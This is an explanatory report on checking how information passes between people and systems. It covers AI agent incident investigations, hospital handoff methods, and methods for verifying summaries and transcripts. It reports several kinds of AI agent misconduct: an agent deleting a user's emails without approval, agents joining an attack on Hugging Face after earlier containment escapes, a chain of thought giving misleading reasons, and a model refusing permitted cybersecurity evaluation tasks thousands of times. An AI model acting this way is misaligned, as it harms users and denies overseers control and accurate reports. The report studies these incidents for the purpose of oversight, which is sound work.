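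The reviews are meant to be blame-free, but Mui and colleagues still want a named person responsible for each correction. That seems a sensible answer to the worry about scapegoats. But the evidence for the scheme is thin. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications of five illustrative cases, but their initials match those of two of the paper's four authors. Nobody has tested the scheme on real incidents across several hospitals.

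An AI agent may take thousands of actions before it does harm, so a single input and output won't explain much. Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of agent incidents into three groups. *System factors* come from how developers trained and built the agent, and *contextual factors* from its task, tools and surroundings. *Cognitive errors* are failures in how the agent interprets information, decides or acts. They are closest to the harm but arise from system and contextual factors.

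In Summer Yue's case, her very large inbox would be a contextual factor, the program that replaced the agent's history with a summary would be a system factor, and deleting emails without her approval would be the cognitive error. To test that explanation, investigators would need the activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Public incident databases rarely contain such records, because companies report voluntarily and the material can be sensitive. Ezell and colleagues also want investigators to see the agent's chain of thought. It can reveal a plan, but it can also give a misleading reason for what the agent did, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5.

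Some root causes lie further back, in a model's training. On 28 July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for investigating root causes, according to its *Updates* page. METR wants companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst incidents in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should find out what happened, which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, and whether the company's planned fixes would address that.

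To find the cause, METR says, investigators need complete transcripts or working copies of the environments, interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved. They also need to search the training data for similar behaviour. An even more thorough study would use *ablation*, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

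With ablation, researchers can run the but-for test as an experiment, by retraining a model without the suspect data or rerunning an agent from an edited transcript. The surgical patient's last two days can't be replayed with a better phone call. The effect is usually a change in how often the behaviour occurs, so researchers need many reruns to measure it. If removing the suspect material cuts the misbehaviour from 60% of runs to 20%, that material is a cause of the behaviour in general, but this doesn't prove that it was decisive in the original run.

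The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was much narrower than METR had proposed. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the investigators agreed to answer seven questions on 29 July, the day after METR published its proposal. The opening of their report, reposted by beSpacific (2026), lists OpenAI's own investigation process and the earlier incidents during training as out of scope. In a letter dated 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked whether OpenAI had restricted the information available to the investigators and requested a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment.

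An investigator following NASA's method would look next at the excluded topics. The six-day study could reconstruct how agents came to join the attack, but investigators would have needed to examine the earlier incidents to explain why training had produced agents that behaved this way. They would also have needed to question the people who received the warning in late May to find out why it went no further.

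## Checks made while information is being passed on

Investigators usually look for a missing fact after harm has happened, but while a nurse and a doctor are still on the phone, either can correct the account in seconds because the nurse has the chart. Hospitals use several checks to make such corrections more likely.

### Read-back

In a *read-back*, the receiver repeats the message so that the sender can correct any mistakes. *Handoffs* gives the example of a laboratory technician who phones a nurse with results for a Mr Green. The nurse asks whether the results are for Mrs Marie White. The technician corrects her and gives Mr Green's full name, identity number and potassium level. The nurse repeats the name and the level, and the technician confirms them.

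Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004), in *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, tested read-back at three healthcare organisations. Anyone who took an urgent laboratory result by phone had to repeat it. In 822 calls, read-back revealed 29 errors (3.5%), and staff corrected all of them. It added an average of 12.8 seconds to a call, or about six minutes of phone time for each corrected error. That is worthwhile if even a few of the errors would have led to the wrong treatment, though the researchers could not know how many would have.

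They also could not count the errors that read-back missed. A read-back compares what the sender said with what the receiver heard, but not with the chart. If the technician reads out the wrong line of the screen, the nurse will repeat the wrong value correctly. If a nurse tells the doctor only that a patient is confused, the doctor can repeat that perfectly and still not know about the patient's sodium level.

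An article on spoken orders in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a case that illustrates this limit. After the pharmacy had closed, staff took the antibiotic Zosyn from a night cabinet and gave a patient two doses. The next day the pharmacy told the nurses that Zosyn is related to penicillin, and they stopped it, presumably because the patient was allergic. The patient was not harmed. A nurse could have read the order back word for word without discovering the problem.

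Repeating the exact words can also hide a misunderstanding. An intern who hears "watch her breathing" can repeat the phrase without knowing about the asthma attack that prompted it. AHRQ's *Tool*, guidance from a US health agency, therefore asks the sender to confirm that the receiver has both received and understood the message. Emails and texts make this harder, because the receiver may not read them promptly and autocorrect may change their meaning.

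Read-back has some experimental support outside the laboratory, from *Read-back improves information transfer in simulated clinical crises* (Boyd, Cumin and colleagues, 2014). Its use varies widely. *Critical insights* cites a study of 121 institutions in which 96% of calls about urgent results included a read-back. *Critical values notification*, a 2015 survey of Nigerian laboratories, found that only 9 of the 38 that phoned results had a read-back policy.

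### SBAR and I-PASS

A *structured handoff* gives the sender a fixed order of topics, which makes a missing topic easier to notice. With SBAR, a nurse phoning about the confused woman would start with the situation, her new confusion, and then give the background, including her low sodium and any drugs that might explain it. Next would come the nurse's assessment of what is wrong and a recommendation for what the doctor should do, such as order treatment now.

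The sodium result belongs under "background", but so do dozens of other facts, and the heading doesn't help the nurse choose among them. In Houston, even forms that listed the relevant findings did not improve the nurses' reports. In their systematic review, *Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety*, Müller, Jürgens and colleagues (2018) found mixed effects on patients and few high-quality studies. SBAR could still improve conversations without measurably affecting patients, since many other things affect whether someone recovers. But the evidence for SBAR is weak relative to how widely it is used.

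I-PASS is a similar structure for handing over a patient at the end of a shift. The letters stand for:

- illness severity, or how sick the patient is
- patient summary
- action list, the tasks for the next shift
- situation awareness and contingency plans, meaning what might go wrong and what to do about it
- synthesis by receiver, in which the receiver sums up the case and asks questions

Some parts of I-PASS address weaknesses in the handoffs described earlier. The Geneva doctors often left the severity of the illness until the end, whereas I-PASS puts it first. The receiver's final summary also tests more than a read-back, because it will probably show if the receiver has misjudged what matters. Like a read-back, though, it can't restore a fact the sender never mentioned, unless the receiver notices the gap and asks.

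### Nine hospitals before and after I-PASS

The main evidence for I-PASS is *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), a study of children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Researchers recorded errors for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and then recorded errors for six more, at the same time of year as the first period. Trainee doctors attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play. Senior doctors watched their handoffs and gave feedback, and the hospitals added the I-PASS headings to their written handoff documents.

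A research nurse at each hospital searched patients' records for possible errors and gathered reports from staff. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it had happened before or after the change.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm caused by errors | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm from treatment without an error | 3.0 | 2.8 |
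| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Across 10,740 admissions, errors fell by 23% and the harm they caused fell by 30%. Handoffs took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient. The changes in medication errors and in harm not caused by errors could be due to chance.

A before-and-after study can't show what would have happened without the programme. The hospitals might have made other improvements in the same year, or staff might have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching. The research nurses also knew which period they were in, and could have searched less thoroughly in the second. The rate of harm without an error stayed steady, which is some evidence against this, since a less thorough search should have lowered that rate too. The two periods covered the same time of year, which rules out a simple seasonal effect, and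 the hospitals started in three waves, so a single outside event is an unlikely explanation.

Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. About two-thirds of the overall reduction came from the two hospitals with the highest initial error rates. These hospitals had the most errors to prevent, but unusually high rates are also likely to fall somewhat even without better handoffs.

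More than half of the reduction came from two types of error, a miscellaneous group and errors in taking a patient's history or examining the patient. The second type fell from 43 to none. Better handoffs might prevent many such errors, but hardly all of them, so a change in how staff recorded incidents may have contributed to the fall. The programme still seems more likely than not to have prevented some errors, but nobody can tell which part of it did so because the hospitals introduced all the parts together.

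### The later trial in 32 hospitals

Starmer, Spector and colleagues introduced the I-PASS programme at 32 hospitals between 2015 and 2017 (*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, 2023). Twelve were community hospitals, and most of the units treated adults or children in general medicine. Doctors who had introduced I-PASS elsewhere coached each site.

According to observers, the share of spoken handoffs in which doctors usually or always covered all five parts rose from 20% to 66%, and the share of written ones rose from 10% to 74%. Good summaries by the receiver also became more common, rising from 31% to 83%. The programme clearly changed how doctors conducted handoffs, at least when they were being observed.

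The evidence about harm is weaker than in the earlier study because it relies on trainee doctors' monthly reports of how many recent patients had been harmed by a poor handoff, which nobody checked against patients' records. Reports of major harm fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per doctor per year, and reports of minor harm fell from 17.5 to 9.3, both drops of about 47%. The training may have made doctors less inclined to blame the handoff when something went wrong, or it may have increased reports by making poor handoffs easier to recognise.

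The researchers chose the hospitals from 80 that had applied, partly for the strength of their teams and institutional support. A hospital that adopts I-PASS reluctantly might see less benefit. Several of the researchers own shares in a company that trains hospitals to use I-PASS. They planned the study before the company existed, and statisticians with no connection to the company analysed the data.

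The difference between the results for I-PASS and SBAR may have little to do with the headings, because the I-PASS hospitals also spent months training doctors, observing them and giving feedback. A hospital that only printed the five headings on a card would have little reason to expect the same results.

### A handoff tool drawn from the record

A *record-based handoff tool* fills in the account automatically from the electronic record, so it can include facts the sender has forgotten, which structure alone can't supply. Schiavi, Mershon and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement of Information Transfer During Simulated Sequential Complete Shift-to-Shift Intraoperative Handoffs*, tested one with anaesthetists, who often replace one another during long operations.

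The researchers ran 32 chains of handoffs about an invented patient with a complicated case, partway through spine surgery. The first trainee in each chain studied the case the day before. The next day, the trainee spent five minutes on unrelated questions, then handed the patient over, either from memory or with the tool. Afterwards the trainee answered 25 questions about the patient, worth up to 50 points, without the tool. The receiver then went through the same steps with the next person. Chains included up to four handoffs, the last one to a member of the teaching staff.

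The first trainees scored an average of 26.7 without the tool and 35.5 with it. Scores then fell by about 4 points per handoff, and the rate of loss didn't differ significantly between the groups.

The tool was better at preventing the worst losses. The lowest score with it was 12 out of 50. Without it, 7 of the 16 chains included at least one score below 12, and a few people remembered almost nothing. Receivers with the tool also asked fewer questions, an average of 12 per handoff compared with 19 without it.

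These results look worse than those for printed sheets, which preserved nearly everything over five handoffs. This is probably because Schiavi and colleagues took the tool away before testing people, so they measured memory, whereas a real anaesthetist can look at the record again. But the tool also contained every fact the researchers asked about. A real tool will lack anything nobody has recorded, such as the patient's leg pain if the nurse mentions it only by phone.

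### What to print

A printed sheet also goes out of date. In *Half-life of a printed handoff document*, Rosenbluth, Jacolbia and colleagues reviewed a day of orders for 100 adult inpatients at a California hospital in 2014. They assumed that a doctor had printed a sheet with each patient's medicines, diet, location and resuscitation status, and worked out when a new order would first have made it wrong.

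The sheet would have been wrong for half the patients after six hours of the night shift, and after only 3.3 hours during the day, when more doctors were writing orders. By the end of the night, 59% of patients had at least one new order. The figure would have been 75% if every patient had been equally likely to get a new order at any time, so some patients' details were much more stable than others'.

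About 90% of the orders concerned medicines, and the researchers question whether a printed sheet should list medicines at all. In the I-PASS study, a medication list was one of nine things that a written handoff should include. The two positions are compatible if the list stays on a screen that updates automatically. The researchers studied a single day at one hospital and did not measure harm, so their results can't show how often an outdated sheet misleads anyone.

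The I-PASS study also looked for dated laboratory results and vital signs. The time matters because a doctor who reads "sodium 118" at four in the morning could be misled if a later test has been done, while "sodium 118 at 6.40 pm" would still be true. A reasonable printed sheet would contain the reason for admission, the severity of the illness, the plan for foreseeable problems and any decisive results with their times. The doctor would check current medicines and resuscitation status in the live record.

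### Questions from the receiver

A question can recover an omitted fact because it prompts the person passing on the information to go back to the source. In another example from *Handoffs*, a nurse is taking over a patient whose medication record shows no painkillers on the last shift. She asks about this, and her colleague realises that she forgot to record a dose of morphine. A tool that copied the record would have left out the morphine too. Without the question, the patient might have received a second dose too soon.

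The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required since 2006 that handoffs include a chance to ask questions. But this is of limited use to a doctor who doesn't suspect that anything is missing. The doctors in Houston seldom asked about findings that the nurse had left out.

A receiver who asks a fixed list of questions for each type of problem can find missing information without first suspecting that it is missing. For a newly confused patient, a doctor might always ask for the latest sodium, blood sugar, oxygen level and temperature, and about any new drugs. If the nurse doesn't know the sodium, they both find out that it is missing, and the nurse can look it up. If the nurse fills in a form instead, the doctor on the phone may never know that a line was skipped.

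Direct evidence for such lists is scarce. The Houston forms were for the person giving the report, so their failure doesn't show whether a list would help the person receiving it. The Houston nurses could often supply a missing finding when a doctor asked, but doctors asked too rarely for this to be good evidence. The anaesthetists without the handoff tool asked more questions than those with it but remembered less, so the number of questions is a poor guide to how much the receiver remembers. Researchers could test a list by repeating the Houston calls and giving the list to half the doctors.

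Even a good list covers only the omissions its designers expected. In the Houston case, for example, the patient's problem was high potassium, but the odd insulin order could easily suggest a blood sugar problem, and a list of questions about blood sugar might not cover potassium. A long list also takes time and may encourage both people to rush.

### Joint calls

In a joint call, everyone who needs the information hears the same account at once. Suppose each person who passes on information conveys, on average, 90% of the important facts they have. If a nurse tells a junior doctor, who then tells a surgeon, the surgeon receives 81% of the nurse's facts on average. If both doctors are on the nurse's call, each hears 90%, and either can ask the nurse questions.

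A joint call could have helped the surgical patient with leg pain, whose nurse phoned only the anaesthetists. If a surgeon had also been on the call, the surgical team would have known about the pain two days before she died, though they might still not have suspected a clot.

When three people hear the same account, they all miss what it leaves out. If a nurse doesn't mention a patient's sodium level, the listeners' agreement about what to do doesn't show that the account was complete. Each listener may also assume that someone else will ask the awkward question.

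A check is stronger when it includes someone with separate knowledge of the source. Some nurses give their end-of-shift report at the bedside, where the patient can listen. One patient in a study cited in *Handoffs* thought this made care safer because patients could correct mistakes. Other patients disliked the practice, and it can expose private information to people nearby. Confused patients may also be unable to correct mistakes.

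Getting the right people together can be difficult. In another study that *Handoffs* cites, only 23% of doctors could identify the nurse mainly responsible for their patient, and 42% of nurses could identify the doctor. Joint calls probably make most sense for urgent or complicated cases that involve several teams. The arguments for them are mostly based on how chains work, and there is little direct evidence of their effect on errors or harm.

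### Reconciling a person's report with a system's log

When people and AI systems share a task, the person taking over may need facts from both a computer log and a colleague's memory. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) built a system that compares the two before writing a handoff report (*Structured State Reconciliation for Human–AI Task Handover*).

It turns both accounts into short statements, such as "Lily is in Room 1". It then sorts the statements by whether both sources support them, only one does, or the sources conflict. Next it removes statements that later events have made out of date. For example, if Lily needed a medicine at noon and received it at ten past, the statement that she needs it is removed. Finally, a language model writes the report from the remaining statements.

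To test it, 13 students played a video game loosely based on a hospital ward. They had ten minutes to fetch medicines and carry messages for five patients, with a memory exercise halfway through to distract them. Each then wrote a report for an imagined successor. The game's log recorded movements and deliveries but not conversations, so only the student could report what a patient had asked for.

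The researchers valued each correct fact by how much searching it would save the next player, and each false one by how much searching it would waste. The students' own reports saved a median of 159 units and wasted 136, while the reconciled reports saved 549 and wasted 46. Reports from the log alone saved significantly less than the reconciled ones but wasted a median of zero. Most of the false information in the reconciled reports came from the students' mistaken memories, and the log often contained nothing to contradict them.

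Adding the person's account is therefore worthwhile only if the extra facts outweigh the extra errors. The researchers also calculated a total penalty, in which wasted searching counted three times as much as searching that the report failed to save. The log alone did better than the reconciled report (275 against 370, where lower is better). The researchers chose the weight of three by hand, and a different task could justify a very different weight.

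The benefit of separate reconciliation steps also depends on the model. GPT-4.1-mini, a small, older model, wasted a median of 180 units when it received both sources and wrote the report directly. With GPT-5.6-terra, a much newer model, the direct approach did at least as well as the separate steps, with a median total cost of 203 against 233. The steps may still be useful because they leave a list of conflicts that a person can inspect, but in the version tested, the final report didn't show which statements came from the log and which from memory.

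Nobody took over a game using these reports, so the study measured what they contained, not whether they helped anyone. The system also set aside most of the students' practical advice, such as which rooms to check first, although such advice made up about a third of what they wrote. The game's log was accurate by design, but an AI agent's log may not be, as the participant with the incomplete pizza order found. Comparing the agent's claims with the actual shopping cart would have revealed the missing item, while comparing two accounts by the same agent might not have.

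The table compares the checks by the errors they can catch, their cost and the evidence for them.

| Check | Can catch | Tends to miss | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-back | Misheard names, values and orders | Facts the sender left out or misread | About 13 seconds per call | Fairly good for mishearing: 822 real calls and a simulation |
| SBAR | A missing topic, such as the patient's background | The particular fact that matters | A form and some training | Weak and mixed |
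| I-PASS | Missing severity, tasks or plans, and some misunderstandings | Facts the sender doesn't know | Training and months of observation | Moderate: two large before-and-after studies |
| Record-based tool | Recorded facts that the sender has forgotten | Unrecorded facts, and changes after printing | Software and upkeep | Moderate for memory: one randomised simulation |
| Receiver's question list | Omissions that its designers expected | Unexpected omissions and wrong answers | A few questions per call | Weak and indirect |
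| Joint call | Losses from retelling, and reports to only one team | Omissions from the shared account | Several people's time at once | Weak and indirect |
| Reconciling report and log | Conflicts and outdated facts | Errors that neither source can expose | Software and a reliable log | Weak: 13 simulated tasks, no recipients |

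## Checking a summary against its source

Read-backs and structured handoffs need two people in conversation. A doctor reading a finished summary at night may have nobody to question, but the source record often still exists, and a person or program can compare the two. The errors this comparison can find depend on whether it starts from the summary or the record.

### Two directions on a five-line record

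Suppose the confused woman's record for the night has five lines:

1. 6.40 pm: sodium 118
2. 7.00 pm: ate half her supper
3. 9.00 pm: took the diuretic she started three days ago
4. 1.50 am: newly confused, doesn't know where she is
5. 1.55 am: temperature 37.0°C, oxygen level 97%

The summary reads: "Confused since the evening. Known dementia. No fever."

A checker who starts from the summary looks in the record for support for each statement. Line 4 puts the start of the confusion at 1.50 am, so "since the evening" is a distortion. No line mentions dementia, so that is a fabrication. Line 5 supports "no fever". The corrected summary reads: "Newly confused at 1.50 am. No fever." All of this is true, but it leaves out the sodium, so the doctor still doesn't know about it.

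A checker who starts from the record asks whether each line matters to the decision and, if so, whether the summary includes it. The summary leaves out the sodium and the new diuretic, which matter, and the supper, which the doctor doesn't need. The oxygen level is debatable, because low oxygen can cause confusion and some doctors would want to know that hers is normal.

Checking what a summary includes takes one comparison per statement, and a short summary has few statements. An omitted fact "leaves no output span to verify" (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*), so checking for omissions means judging the importance of everything in the record. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) collected the notes from 5,000 hospital stays, which averaged about 580 sentences per stay. They point out that research on checking AI summaries has concentrated on hallucinations,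 although clinicians find omissions more often.

### Links and fixed lists of questions

Linking each statement to its source passage makes it quicker to check what a summary includes. Building the summary from a fixed list of questions, such as "What was the latest sodium?", makes the writer less likely to forget an expected fact. The heart-failure system that Verma and colleagues tested in 2025 used both methods.

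Having a summary made no clear difference to the eight physicians' speed or accuracy. Practice had a clearer effect on speed, as the physicians averaged 12.5 minutes on their first patient and 8.6 on their last. Those who relied on the summary for more questions also finished faster, with no clear change in accuracy. But they chose when to rely on it, and may have done so more often when the answers were easy to find.

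Every summary in the study had references, so the results can't show what the references contributed. The physicians valued them, but had to scroll to the bottom of the summary to find them and then open the note themselves. All 19 questions concerned the patient's heart failure, which was also the subject of the list, so a summary that left out an unrelated problem would have lost few marks.

A link can't point to a fact that the summary omits. If no note mentions a patient's low sodium, the summary will omit it and every reference will still be correct. The physicians seem to have been wary of such gaps. They used the summary alone for 82.7% of questions about heart procedures, but only 27.6% of questions about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common group of heart drugs. A physician answering the second kind of question often has to be sure that something is not in the record. Verma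 and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to confirm that a fact is present than to trust that it is absent.

A fixed list can help here if the summary shows which items are blank. "Sodium: not found in the notes searched" gives the doctor a reason to look elsewhere, but a paragraph that never mentions sodium doesn't. There is some evidence that visible gaps help language models. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could tell what was missing from a document. They did badly, especially when less was missing, but improved substantially when a placeholder marked each gap. Newer models may need this help less.

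### Splitting a summary into claims

A program can check what a summary includes by splitting it into separate claims, comparing each claim with the source, and reporting those the source doesn't support. The splitting matters because a sentence can be partly right. "Confused since the evening" is true about the woman's state but false about when it began, and a program that judged the whole sentence might accept it.

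Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, used five language models to check summaries of cancer research. The models extracted nearly 20,000 claims from 226 summaries, then voted on whether the original paper's abstract supported each one. Medical experts checked several hundred of the claims by hand.

The experts often disagreed with one another. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.43. The panel of five models agreed better with the experts as a group, with a kappa of 0.67. That is encouraging, but 0.67 was the best result from several voting rules, and came from requiring at least four models to accept a claim. The models were also from 2024 or earlier, and the research team included employees of the drug company Pfizer.

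A flag from such a checker means that the claim isn't in the source, not that it is false. The panel classed 9.6% of claims in the AI-written scientific summaries as hallucinations, compared with 40.6% in the human-written plain-language summaries. Stenzl and colleagues think the human writers had added explanations for lay readers. The two sets also covered different papers, so the figures don't give a fair comparison of people and models. In a hospital, such a checker might flag a correct explanation of a drug and fail to flag a missing blood result.

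### Looking for what should be there

One way to automate the search for omissions is to have a model write questions from the source, then have a model answer them from the summary alone. If the model can't answer "What was her latest sodium?", the sodium is a candidate omission. But the questions may also include "What did she eat for supper?", so the program still needs a way to judge which ones matter.

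Lin and colleagues took that judgement from doctors' past behaviour. For thousands of hospital stays, they had a language model label whether each sentence in the notes was reflected in the summary a clinician had written. About 36% of the sentences were, mostly indirectly. They then trained a smaller model to predict which sentences a clinician would have included for a new patient. OmitEHR checks the 100 highest-ranked sentences against the AI-written summary and lists those the summary doesn't cover. This took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary.

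For each of 25 hospital stays, two clinicians independently reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions from OmitEHR and ten from a system that used a language model to judge importance. The clinicians didn't know which system had produced which candidate. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of OmitEHR's candidates per summary as meaningful omissions, compared with 3.3 of the other system's.

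More than half of OmitEHR's suggestions were useful to someone, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries left out a good deal. But the test counted confirmed omissions only among the candidates, so it can't show what share of all omissions OmitEHR missed. Sentences ranked 101st or lower never reach the second stage, however important they are.

OmitEHR learns from past summaries, so it predicts what clinicians usually include, which may differ from what the next doctor needs. If clinicians habitually leave out plans for stable long-term conditions, for example, the model will learn that such plans don't belong in a summary. The training labels were also imperfect. Two clinicians who labelled a sample of sentences agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.65, but the model that labelled the training data agreed with them at only 0.45 and 0.41.

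Karkehabadi and colleagues tested a method that doesn't search the summary for the missing fact at all. They change one fact in the source, for instance from "nearly three quarters of primary schools" to "nearly two thirds", and leave the summary as it is. A language model then scores how probable the summary is given each version:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

Here S is the summary, X is the original source, X′ is the altered source, and ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. Δ should be large if the summary includes the fact, because the summary then fits the altered source less well, and small if the summary omits it.

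They tested this on 80 pairs of summaries. In each pair, one summary included a particular fact and the other omitted it. When they averaged over several alterations, the method scored the incomplete summary as more suspect in 76% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%, and the best conventional check reached 64%. With a single alteration the method reached 71% to 78%, but this fell to between 59% and 62% after correcting for the effect of harmless rewording, so much of the signal came from the wording rather than the meaning.

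These were small models, and a much stronger one might do better. But the test was easier than real use in one important way, because the researchers told the program which fact to look for. A hospital checking a summary would not usually know which fact was missing.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes as the summariser

A second checking model adds less protection if it tends to misread the same passages as the first. Suppose 100 summaries each contain an error and the first checker misses 20 of them. A second checker with the same miss rate would leave about four errors if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, but all 20 if it misses exactly the same errors.

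Models from one family share much of their training, so they may well share mistakes. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, warn that models used as graders sometimes favour their own output or that of similar models. In the clinicians' test of OmitEHR, Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the summaries and checked what they covered. If it treated "started apixaban" as an adequate account of a switch between two blood thinners when writing, it could easily do so again when checking. All five models that checked claims for Stenzl and colleagues were among the ten that wrote the summaries.

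*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a model from another developer adds. The researchers built *scanners*, language models instructed to look for a particular problem, and ran them on transcripts of AI agents taking tests. One problem was an agent having access to the answer it was supposed to work out. A scanner using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 70% of these cases, one using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42%, and the two together caught 75%. If their misses had been unrelated, they should have caught about 83% together (1 − 0.30 × 0.58).

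For faulty tools, the two scanners together caught 78%, the rate expected if their misses were unrelated. The estimates are too imprecise to conclude much from the difference. They suggest that a checker from another developer can help, but that multiplying the two miss rates is not a reliable way to estimate how often both would miss the same error. A direct test would give the same summaries to one checker from the summariser's family and one from another family, then compare the errors each missed.

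Across the four problems in the study, individual scanners caught between 17% and 93% of cases. They also raised many false alarms. Only 16% of GPT-5.4's flags for faulty tools were correct. In one test, the agent was supposed to install missing software itself, but the scanner didn't have this information and often reported the missing software as a fault. True performance could be worse than these figures, because the human graders could see the scanners' reports and may have followed them.

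### What a clean sample proves

The simplest way to judge a large set of summaries is to check a random sample. If a share *p* of the summaries contain an error, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hospital that checks 100 randomly chosen summaries and finds no fabrications can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% contain one. If it produces 10,000 summaries a year, up to about 300 could still contain fabrications.

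The calculation assumes that the reader notices every error. If the reader catches only a share *s* of them, the bound rises to about 3/(*ns*). Mohl and colleagues calculated that ruling out a problem that affected 5% of transcripts would take about 75 clean transcripts if people caught 80% of cases, and about 120 if a scanner caught half. A reader who checks only the statements in the summary catches no omissions, so *s* is zero for omissions, and no number of clean samples from that reader provides evidence about missing facts.

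Random samples are also poor at finding rare events. Suppose six of 141,006 runs are serious, roughly the situation in Anthropic's July search. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 4%

Someone would have to read about 55,000 runs to have a 95% chance. If a sample of 1,000 contained nothing serious, the whole set could still contain more than 400 serious runs under the 3/*n* bound.

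A targeted search improves the odds by focusing on the runs most likely to be serious. Suppose a filter for signs of internet access flags 2% of the runs, or about 2,800, including five of the six serious ones. Someone who then reads 1,000 randomly chosen flagged runs has about an 89% chance of finding at least one serious run, but can't find the sixth because the filter missed it.

Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend reading some of the transcripts that a scanner did not flag. Mohl and colleagues aimed to have people read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each test, and weighted each result by the number of transcripts it represented. This method works when a problem is fairly common. They estimate that a usable miss rate needs about 100 confirmed cases. People would have to screen about 1,000 transcripts to find that many if one in ten has the problem, and the method can't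 work if the whole set contains only six cases.

### Planting known cases

When real cases are too rare, investigators can add cases they have made themselves, run the search as usual and count how many of the added cases it finds. If it finds 45 of 50, the estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% range of roughly 3% to 22%. If it finds all 60, the same 3/*n* rule puts the miss rate below about 5%.

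By the same reasoning, Anthropic's rediscovery of its four known incidents rules out only a miss rate above about 53%.

The result applies to real cases only if the planted ones are equally hard to find. Stenzl and colleagues had GPT-4o alter 1,076 correct claims in three ways each, from a subtle change to an outright contradiction. The checkers accepted claims less often as the alterations became more severe. A test that used only contradictions would have made the checkers look better than they were. Planted omissions should also vary in severity, since a missing operation is easier to notice than a missing "probably".

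Mohl and colleagues planted problems by altering the tests, so that real agents ran into them and produced realistic transcripts. They used these transcripts only to develop the scanners and measured performance on natural cases, so that a scanner could not score well just by recognising problems the researchers had planted. This left them with too few cases for precise estimates.

A researcher can plant an omission in a summary by deleting one fact from a complete version, as Karkehabadi and colleagues did. To test the whole chain, the researcher can put a decisive fact in a simulated chart and see whether it reaches the doctor, as the Houston phone study did. Planted facts should go in copies of records, because someone might otherwise treat a real patient for an invented sodium level of 118.

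### How the UK AI Security Institute reads transcripts

The most common summary of an AI agent's test results is its *pass rate*, the share of tasks it solved. In a 2025 case study, the UK AI Security Institute examined the 6,390 transcripts behind the pass rates of nine models, each of which had attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. Many of the transcripts were more than 10,000 words long.

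Staff read some of the failed attempts and noticed that one model kept refusing to do the work. They then measured the length of every transcript and found that about 30% of this model's transcripts had around 800 messages. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually entered its refusals through the answer-submission tool, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

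The pass rate counted all of these as failures. That was accurate, but it left out that the model hadn't tried, which mattered because the institute wanted to know what the model was capable of. Someone had to go back to the transcripts to find this, because checking the pass rate against the scores it came from could not have revealed it.

The institute also had another language model scan the messages for statements such as "the task can't be solved". Scanning one message at a time was more reliable than giving the scanner a whole transcript. Asking the scanner one question about each of 90 long transcripts cost about £30, so doing this for all 6,390 might have cost around £2,000. Staff only spot-checked the scanner's results, and the institute acknowledges that a statistical test would have been better.

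The later guidance from Dubois and colleagues, who include staff from the institute and METR, is stricter. It keeps the early reading by hand and adds a set of human labels for testing each scanner. Scanners should quote the passage that supports a finding, because they sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. In the worked example, a scanner for refusals matched a researcher's labels 99% of the time. But refusals tend to be explicit, and Mohl and colleagues found much lower rates for other problems, so the 99% figure is a poor guide to how well other scanners work.

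For questions of judgement, such as whether a response was harmful, the guidance calls for several human readers who haven't seen the scanner's verdict. The overlap between two readers' lists also indicates how many problems both missed, provided the second reader hasn't seen the first one's list. Suppose one reader finds 20 problems, another finds 18, and 12 are on both lists. The second reader found 12 of the first reader's 20, or 60%. If the second reader's 18 are also 60% of all the problems, there are about 30 in total. Together the two have found 26, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, since a problem that is hard for one reader to spot is usually hard for the other.

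### Which check for which error

The table ranks the checks for each type of error. Few studies have compared the checks directly, so the ranking is based partly on the studies above and partly on what each check can detect.

| Error | Best first check | Useful addition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Automated claim check by a model from another family | A person opens the links for flagged claims | Flags true background that isn't in the source |
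| Distortion | A person opens the links for decisive values, dates and doubts | Automated claim check | Subtle changes slip through |
| Omission of an expected fact | Fixed list of questions with visible gaps | Questions drawn from the source | Covers only what the list's designers expected |
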